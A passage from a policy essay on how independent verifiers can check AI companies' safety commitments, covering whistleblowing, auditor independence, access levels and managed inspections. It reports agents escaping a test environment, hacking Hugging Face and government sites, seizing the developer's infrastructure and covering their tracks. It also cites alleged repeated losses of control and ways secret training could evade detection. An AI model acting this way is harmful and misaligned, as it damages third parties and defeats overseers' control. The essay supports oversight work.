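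That last list does not include outside evaluators. An engineer who tells the attorney general that the company has broken its own safety framework is probably protected, because the Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but these provisions don't protect the engineer for telling METR. Reporting a broken promise under the White House Accord may not be protected at all, since the Accord isn't a law.

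Confidentiality agreements are the other obstacle. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI then dropped those terms, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still usually forbid employees from describing unpublished work to outsiders. That includes evaluators, unless the company has agreed otherwise.

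Before the interviews start, the verifier should ask the company for a written waiver that releases current and former staff, including contractors, from their duty of confidentiality for anything they tell the verifier. The verifier would then have to protect the company's secrets. The company should send the waiver to everyone it covers, and the verifier can check this by asking interviewees whether they have read it.

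### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House Accord, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a more specific allegation from The Wall Street Journal, that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

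Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this. It said on 2 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and it signed them in mid-November.

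The two accounts could describe the same act. If an employee gives an evaluator confidential material without permission, OpenAI can call it mishandling information and the employee can call it talking to an evaluator. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* cites a BBC report that the three were not fired for raising safety concerns, which is compatible with both accounts. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, whether the rule was clear beforehand, and how OpenAI had treated others who broke it, none of which is public.

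There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated open criticism. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later he was no longer at the company, and his colleagues may have given more weight to his departure than to his post when judging whether they could criticise it openly.

The dismissals are a problem for a verifier whichever account is right. An engineer deciding whether to mention a broken rule now knows that people have lost their jobs after dealing with evaluators, and may not know exactly what is allowed. SB 53 would offer little reassurance, for the reason above. The new contracts could help by giving staff an approved way to talk, but only if they can use it without asking a manager first. The verifier could use an anonymous survey to measure how afraid staff are to talk,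 and should report how many people declined an interview.

### Secret recording on farms and in offices

After a series of undercover investigations, several American states passed laws to stop people from filming abuse on farms, which critics call ag-gag laws. In 2012, Iowa made it a crime to lie on a farm job application in order to do something the owner hadn't authorised. In 2014, Idaho banned recording inside farms without the owner's consent. A federal appeals court struck down Idaho's recording ban in 2018 as a violation of free speech, but upheld a ban on lying to get a farm job with the intention of harming the business.

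North Carolina's 2015 version is more relevant to AI because it isn't limited to farms. It lets any employer sue an employee who copies documents or records in non-public areas and uses the material against the employer. In 2023 another appeals court blocked its use against newsgathering. An engineer who copied a log for an evaluator might still struggle to persuade a court that this was newsgathering.

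Missouri limits undercover investigations indirectly, by requiring a farm worker who films suspected abuse to give the recording to the police within 24 hours. An investigator who hands over her first clip loses her cover before she can find out whether the abuse was isolated or routine, whereas the investigator at Hallmark filmed for weeks.

A contract that requires an embedded evaluator to report every fault to the company immediately could have a similar effect, because staff would fix each fault before a pattern emerged. The evaluator has to report an agent loose on the internet within minutes, but can wait until the end of the month to report a late review of an alert.

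Undercover recording would suit AI companies badly, and protected interviews would probably yield more evidence. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder, concealed in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and the alleged aim was to capture confidential conversations about OpenAI's technology rather than to expose misconduct. But a recorder that caught a manager ordering someone to switch off a monitoring system would also catch trade secrets, and California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. Video would also be less useful than it is on a farm, where it can show a worker kicking a calf, because a monitoring system looks the same on camera whether it is on or off.

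### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

The victim of an agent's attack has evidence that the company can't control, and may notice the attack first. In July 2026 the order of events was:

1. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
2. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
3. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
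4. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents.
5. On 21 July, OpenAI announced this publicly.

The last date comes from Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, an outside company's logs revealed a loss of control that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. The delay also mattered because the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure happened three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

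Hugging Face's logs showed when the attackers arrived, which stolen credentials they used and what they did. Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn what instructions the agents had received, what they were trying to achieve, and that about 500 other agents had used the same message board without joining the attack.

But these logs can disprove one important claim. If a company says that the agents in a test could not reach outside systems, a single confirmed break-in proves it wrong, whatever the company's own records contain. A year without complaints doesn't confirm the claim, because outsiders may not have noticed a break-in.

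A verifier should test a victim's records too. The best check is to match details across both sides' records that neither side could have guessed, such as a stolen password or the exact size of a file. The two sides' clocks may disagree by minutes, which can reverse the apparent order of events. Victims often rebuild their servers after an attack, so the verifier should ask for a copy of the original logs, with its cryptographic hash, before the clean-up destroys them. A victim may exaggerate the damage if it plans to sue, or play it down if it is worried about its customers.

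The agents may also have tampered with the victim's logs. The Straits Times' report mentions a finding by the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission.

By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). OpenAI stressed that a notice didn't necessarily mean that anyone had accessed private information. A verifier could pick 20 of these organisations at random and ask each one whether its logs agree with the notice. If all 20 say they do, she can be 95% confident that no more than about one notice in seven was wrong.

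This would not find organisations that OpenAI never notified. To reach them, the company or the verifier could publish traces the agents leave, such as the addresses they connected from, so that anyone can search their own logs.

### Cloud bills, chips, power and network traffic

If a company starts a training run it promised not to start, no victim will report it, but the company's suppliers may notice because large runs use so much computing power and electricity. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. That is 108 million chip-hours, which would cost $216 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run draws 70 megawatts, about as much as 58,000 American homes.

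Researchers have studied this kind of evidence mainly for agreements between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI development. They involve security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Most of the technology still has to be built or stress-tested, so for now a verifier has to use records that suppliers already keep for other reasons.

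| Record | What it can show | Innocent explanation for a high reading | How training could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours rented, and when | The company reserved chips and pays for them even when they are idle | It trains in its own data centre, or another firm rents the chips |
| Chip inventory | The most computing the company could do | Chips sit in storage or wait for a power connection | It rents chips that are missing from the inventory |
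| Power use | How hard a site is working | More customers, a large test or hot weather | Training replaces other work, so the total doesn't change |
| Network records | How much data the chips exchange with each other and with users | Backups, or a large model spread over many chips to serve customers | The training method produces traffic that resembles ordinary use |

An inventory is the simplest of these to interpret because it shows the most computation a company could do in a given time, though not what the chips are used for. A company with only 5,000 of the same chips would need 900 days to complete the run above.

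Power readings taken every second can reveal patterns that a monthly electricity bill does not show. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in step. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models. When chips serve customers, power use changes more gradually with demand, peaking each day and falling at night.

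However, a smooth power reading doesn't rule out training. Large swings in power use can damage grid equipment, and in 2025 engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published methods for smoothing them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, also spends much of its time generating text, so its power use looks much more like that of serving customers. Verifiers could also mistake other work for training. For example, a power meter could not have shown that OpenAI's ExploitGym run was a test.

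False alarms are a serious problem when secret training is rare. Suppose a company trains secretly in one week out of 50, and a power test catches 95% of those weeks but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Only about 16% of the flagged weeks would involve secret training. If a test of network records had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, 65% of the weeks flagged by both tests would involve secret training. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since a huge safety evaluation could trigger both. The verifier should treat a flag as a reason to ask which jobs ran that week, and then check the answer against the scheduler's log and the accounts of the people on duty.

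The verifier also has to get records directly from the supplier. Financial auditors learned this from Parmalat, an Italian dairy company whose auditors relied on a letter confirming that a subsidiary had almost €4 billion at Bank of America. In December 2003 the bank said that the letter was a forgery. A cloud provider won't discuss a customer without permission, so the AI company should sign a letter authorising the provider to answer the verifier directly. The verifier should find the provider's contact details independently of the AI company.

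Suppliers are not neutral either. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so most of its supplier records are its own. The electricity utility is the most independent source left, but its records show the least about what the chips are doing.

### Evidence that a court can compel

These people and businesses can all refuse to help a verifier, but a state can order them to cooperate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance.

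California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains one side's allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. No court has ruled on any of them. California alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing experimental models, though it had assured the public that these tests were under strict control
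- it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the July attack, that agents had escaped the test environment
- it failed to follow its own internal policies
- it admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing
- it refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

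OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The figure of 80 is probably the most useful evidence for a verifier, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it, though so far it is known only through the company's opponent in court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that it counts incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A verifier could ask for the list of incidents and compare it with the list of more than 100 notified organisations. The totals needn't match, since one incident can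 affect several organisations or none. But every notified organisation should correspond to at least one incident, and any that doesn't would suggest the list of incidents is incomplete.

OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, which it had invited to investigate. If the complaint is accurate, it gave the attorney general far less, despite the attorney general's legal powers. This is probably because METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the attorney general wants to assess them and can ask a court for penalties.

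The penalties may not deter OpenAI much. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

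The lawsuit may be more useful as a source of evidence. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery will be slow, and a settlement could end it before much becomes public. The records also have to survive until then, and Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

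A lawsuit can also make a verifier's job harder, because the company's lawyers will tell staff to say as little as possible while it lasts. The verifier's agreement should therefore provide for interviews to continue during litigation and entitle the verifier to a copy of everything the company gives to the authorities. The company will already have collected those documents, so sharing them should add little cost.

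## Who chooses and pays the verifier

Two auditors can read the same complete and genuine records and report different findings. Suppose a company promised that a person would review every serious alert within four hours. According to its log, staff reviewed 188 of 200 serious alerts on time and nine late, and the other three have no recorded review time. One auditor reports nine breaches and three cases she couldn't decide. Another reports that the company "substantially" kept its promise, with minor exceptions. Neither has lied, but a company that picks its own auditor will probably rehire the second.

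Letting companies choose their auditors can distort findings across an industry even if no auditor becomes more lenient. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and half are lenient, and each year every company keeps a lenient auditor but replaces a strict one with an auditor picked at random. In the first year half of the companies have a strict auditor, but by the fourth year only about 6% do. In practice, strict auditors will also notice who gets rehired and may become more lenient. An auditor whose client only wants a favourable report can also charge less, because much of the work becomes unnecessary.

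### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the inspected firm no longer chooses its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where a court had introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator.

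The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, would have cost about $800. At that price, many auditors presumably made up some of their readings.

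The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced.
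- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

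Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. They faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator usually threatened to close plants that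 exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so for small violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money and carry on as before. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for paying for accuracy, though it comes from a comparison over time rather than a randomised test.

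An AI company that pays its auditor through a pool and changes nothing else therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that its audits are honest. The effect on pollution may carry over to AI even less well. Plants cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could punish polluters, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face only bad publicity.

### What factory auditors write down

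Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

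Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams recorded about 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Auditors with seven extra training courses recorded about one more violation per audit, but graduate degrees made no clear difference. Surprise visits made no clear difference either, a result similar to that of the Danish hospital trial.

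These comparisons account for lasting differences between factories and for how many audits each had already had. But nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. Nobody repeated the audits to check which reports were right either, so a team that records more violations may be more thorough or just fussier.

The 8% is much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat, partly because the two figures measure different things, but probably also because the factories paid without having much choice. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and they could switch auditors if the audits were useless. In Gujarat the plants both chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator had largely stopped reading the reports. If this explanation is right, verifiers should worry more about who can replace them than about who pays them.

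### Money and access at AI companies

METR doesn't take payment from the AI companies it assesses, but it uses their models for free. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing power and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff and collaborators also have close personal relationships with employees of these companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

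The pressure on METR comes mostly from its need for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew, while investigating OpenAI, that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few auditors would admit this, and they stand by their conclusions. But they don't identify the affected passages, so readers can't correct for the effect. It seems reasonable to trust the report's counts, which another investigator could repeat, more than its tone or emphasis.

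Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a more traditional conflict of interest. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, with access to test models and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work.

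Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) focuses on that admission. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and is discussing a pilot with METR, which would use its own money.

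Accenture and Anthropic are also commercial partners. They have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, and NPR reports that the partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. An Accenture consultant could be selling Claude to a bank while a colleague at Faculty decides whether to report that Anthropic skipped a safety test. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

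Accenture's size may not guarantee its independence, even if it has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's revenue, but it was a very important client for the Houston office that did the audit. Andersen failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in history.

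On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Its minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

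Accenture appears to meet the first condition and fail the second. The third is harder to judge because the companies haven't published their contract. Even a flat fee depends on the findings if a company renews the contract only after a favorable report. None of the three conditions covers who picks the evaluator, which was the first thing Duflo and colleagues changed in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What a harsh finding could cost the verifier |
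|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant's business next year |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Nothing from the plant |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI invites METR | METR's own funds, plus free model use | Future access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The evaluation contract and the joint business |

### Pooling, assignment, rotation and second checks

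*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. This is affordable, but capital spending is a poor basis for the charge because a company that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have little of it. Total spending on computing power would be fairer.

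The fund's independence would depend on who runs it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it with advice from industry and civil society, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, could provide the initial funding. That is fine as long as the Forum doesn't also appoint the board. No single company could then reward an assessor for being lenient, but the companies together might still prefer a fund that hires lenient assessors.

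Having an outside body assign the verifier deals more directly with the problem of companies shopping for a lenient one. A random draw works best with many candidates, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. For a given AI company, perhaps three or four verifiers would have the skills, the security and no serious conflict of interest. Even a draw among so few would stop the company from choosing the most lenient. The company may have a good reason to refuse a verifier, such as a past leak, so the rules could let it reject one candidate if it explains why in writing.

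Rotation is the most familiar remedy and probably the weakest on its own. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, yet almost a third of the readings were false. If the company picks each new auditor, rotation gives it another chance to find a lenient one. Rotation also loses knowledge, since an embedded evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings. A sensible compromise would keep the organisation for several years but replace some of its staff each year, which would also address the 4% drop that Short and colleagues found with returning auditors.

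Second checks may suit AI companies better than they suited factories. The colleges that rechecked plants in Gujarat typically arrived ten days after the auditor, by which time a plant's pollution might have changed. A company's log entries should be the same months later if someone has kept them safely, so a second verifier can recount the late reviews and should get the same number.

If another body rechecks a random 20% of a verifier's findings, it has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten findings shaded in the company's favour, but only a 20% chance of rechecking a single serious one. The second body should therefore recheck all the most serious findings and a random sample of the rest. Like the engineering colleges, it should have no prospect of winning the main contract, because a competitor might exaggerate mistakes to get the job. A government institute would be a natural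 choice. Duflo and colleagues warn that even independent checkers might start colluding with auditors after a few years.

Paying verifiers for accuracy is harder to apply to AI safety commitments. It could work for counts, such as the number of alerts that staff reviewed late, but two competent verifiers may honestly disagree about whether a safety test was hard enough. Paying them a bonus when they agree would encourage them to guess each other's opinion rather than report their own.

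### Few verifiers and voluntary access

A serious argument against strict independence rules is that almost nobody qualified could meet them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that verifiers need expertise, which probably means they have worked for or with the companies before. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at a frontier company, or had friends there, would leave mostly people who couldn't understand the logs.

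However, some ties are much easier to cut than others. The rules should require verifiers to sell shares, end consulting contracts and decline joint ventures. A verifier who spent five years at OpenAI can't undo that, so for past jobs and friendships it is more realistic to require disclosure and have someone else lead the work on that company. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used to report its rushed test of Astra, already includes questions about conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps, but readers must still guess how much a conflict affected the finding.

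The other objection is that access to an AI company is voluntary, and a company that dislikes its verifier can stop cooperating. OpenAI describes its outside testing as built on sustained relationships and trusted access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack got most of their transcripts only because OpenAI invited them back. A verifier that OpenAI hadn't picked and didn't trust might have had to work from the first small batch of transcripts.

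But the companies can exploit this dependence, because verifiers have very few potential clients. Only six companies signed the White House Accord. A verifier dropped by one of them loses a large part of its market, while an auditor in Gujarat who lost a plant could find another. Having few verifiers does give each one a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can encourage better audits, but point to recent American experience as evidence that this isn't always enough.

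While access remains voluntary, a second check is probably the easiest remedy for a company to accept, because the company can keep a verifier it trusts and the second body needs to see only the evidence behind a sample of findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is non-exclusive and that Anthropic expects to use several evaluators at once. Anthropic could therefore ask another of them to recheck Accenture's work, preferably one that Anthropic neither chose nor paid.

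Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such laws would make verifiers depend much less on developers' goodwill, but they wouldn't by themselves stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for more than a decade when Duflo and colleagues found how many of the readings were false. The Illinois audit law has the same flaw, since the developer hires its own auditor.

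## What the verifier may see and publish

Even a verifier whom the company neither chose nor paid has to work inside the company's systems, on terms the company accepts. The company has good reasons to be careful, because its model weights are valuable to thieves, competitors could copy its training methods, and knowing the details of its safeguards would make them easier to bypass. But a verifier who sees only what the company is happy to show will miss most problems, and one who needs the company's permission to publish may have to stay quiet about the problems they do find.

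### Levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper separates three things a company can give: access to the model, information about it, and time. It then combines the first two into three levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same levels.

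| Level | What the evaluator gets | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers to questions, with basic documentation | Ways round the safeguards, or misuse of a version without them |
| AL2, grey-box | Some of the model's internals, permission to fine-tune it, and more about its training and safeguards | The model's size and parts of its design, and weaknesses in its safety filters |
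| AL3, white-box | The weights, the training data and full documentation | The model itself and the methods behind it |

Data that help an evaluator often also help someone trying to steal the company's secrets. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. An evaluator who can see these probabilities needs far fewer repeated tests to get a reliable score, but a skilled outsider can also use them to work out parts of the model's architecture. Giving evaluators more time reveals fewer secrets than sharing such data, but it takes up the company's staff time and can delay a release. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

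Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work ends. METR's stolen access key shows that such risks are real. Google supported the project, and people from frontier companies took part in its workshops, so the list probably reflects what the companies worry about. Charnock and colleagues think that a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that companies could probably reduce the risk with safeguards already used in other industries.

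Both frameworks focus on evaluating models and barely cover the records needed to verify commitments, such as review times, approvals and lists of who had access. Most of these records are also much less valuable to a thief than the model weights. The main exceptions are full transcripts and internal messages, which can contain almost anything the company knows.

### The verifier's own secrets

A verifier also has information it wants to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the company wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the company also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. They argue that current arrangements for outside evaluation don't solve this problem, and protect evaluators' privacy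 particularly badly.

Evaluators may want to hide their test questions from the company whose model they are testing. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can record the questions and may train a later model on them. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, not the fully secret set. Evaluators may also want to hide their scoring methods, because a company that knows them can build a model to score well.

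A verifier would mostly need to hide her suspicions from the company's managers. Suppose she searches the logs for 14 March because an engineer told her that the monitor was off that day. If managers can see her searches, they learn which day worries her and can probably guess who told her.

Companies usually log what visitors do on their systems, and Charnock and colleagues recommend this as a safeguard against leaks. The company's security team or an outside firm could hold the log and open it only if someone suspects a leak. The verifier can also hide which runs interest her by asking for more than she needs. If she requests the ten runs she wants along with 90 random ones, the company can't tell which ten matter, and the other 90 give her a useful sample.

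A human observer would be harder to work around. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion between AI companies and evaluators in October 2026 included having company employees watch embedded teams at work. It is reasonable for an escort to check that nobody photographs a screen, but one who reads what the verifier is working on would learn her methods, and few engineers would tell her anything awkward with a colleague in the room.

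### Rooms, accounts and sealed queries

The simplest way to protect data is to keep them on the company's premises. The verifier reads them in a controlled room, on the company's machines, using a temporary account that expires automatically. Banks and drug companies already let inspectors work under similar rules.

Limiting how much data can leave the room protects model weights very well because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If only one megabyte can leave each day, which is plenty for notes and draft findings, smuggling out the weights would take about 2,700 years.

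A trade secret about training may be short enough for a verifier to remember after she leaves, so companies also want control over where evaluators work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, and Reuters reports that companies discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That restriction would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, the very few qualified verifiers might have to be split among the companies, and none could compare one company with another.

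Sometimes the verifier can reach a finding without reading the data. For example, she could write a program that counts the serious alerts in March that staff reviewed more than four hours late, and the company could run it in a sealed system that releases only the total.

The verifier can plant a few harmless test alerts beforehand to check that the program runs on the real log. The company has to watch for combinations of queries that reveal too much. If one query shows that 50,000 chips were busy and another that excludes a certain team shows 42,000, anyone can work out that the team was using 8,000.

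More advanced tools could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where a program can use data that neither side can read directly. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. These limits are a serious obstacle to testing a frontier model. But counting late reviews in a log takes very little computation, so verifiers may be able to use these tools to check commitments sooner than evaluators can use them to test models.

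### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments faced a harder version of this conflict when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The site could be a military base or a chemical plant with valuable secrets. The Convention therefore allows what it calls managed access. Under Part X of its Verification Annex, the inspected government may:

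- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the Convention
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

In exchange, the government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach. For instance, if it covers a machine, it might let an inspector see the pipes leading into the machine.

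AI companies could adopt most of these rules. The limit on sample analysis works like a sealed query, because inspectors learn whether a nerve agent is present but not how the plant makes its products. Letting inspectors choose the buildings protects most of the site, yet the owner cannot predict which parts they will enter. The duty to offer other proof would be the most valuable rule to copy. A company that refused to show its training code would then have to give the verifier other evidence, for example that the code never trained a model to hide its reasoning.

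An inspector can see that a sheet is covering something, but a verifier looking at a database can't see that 40 rows were left out. The company should therefore give the verifier a list of everything it withheld, with a reason for each item.

Delayed access is also a bigger problem for AI logs than for chemical sites. A government can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, while the inspectors monitor what leaves it. Chemical traces are hard to remove in that time, but an administrator can edit a log in seconds. An AI company should therefore send out cryptographic fingerprints of the relevant logs before it starts negotiating over access.

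The Convention is weaker evidence that managed access works than its careful rules might suggest. No government requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so these rules have been tested only in practice runs. Governments also accepted the rules by treaty, while an AI company that made a voluntary commitment can still tell its verifier to leave.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The four assessors that signed with OpenAI in November are Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a non-profit lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

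The detailed terms vary a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those organizations' agreements, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of all four agreements.

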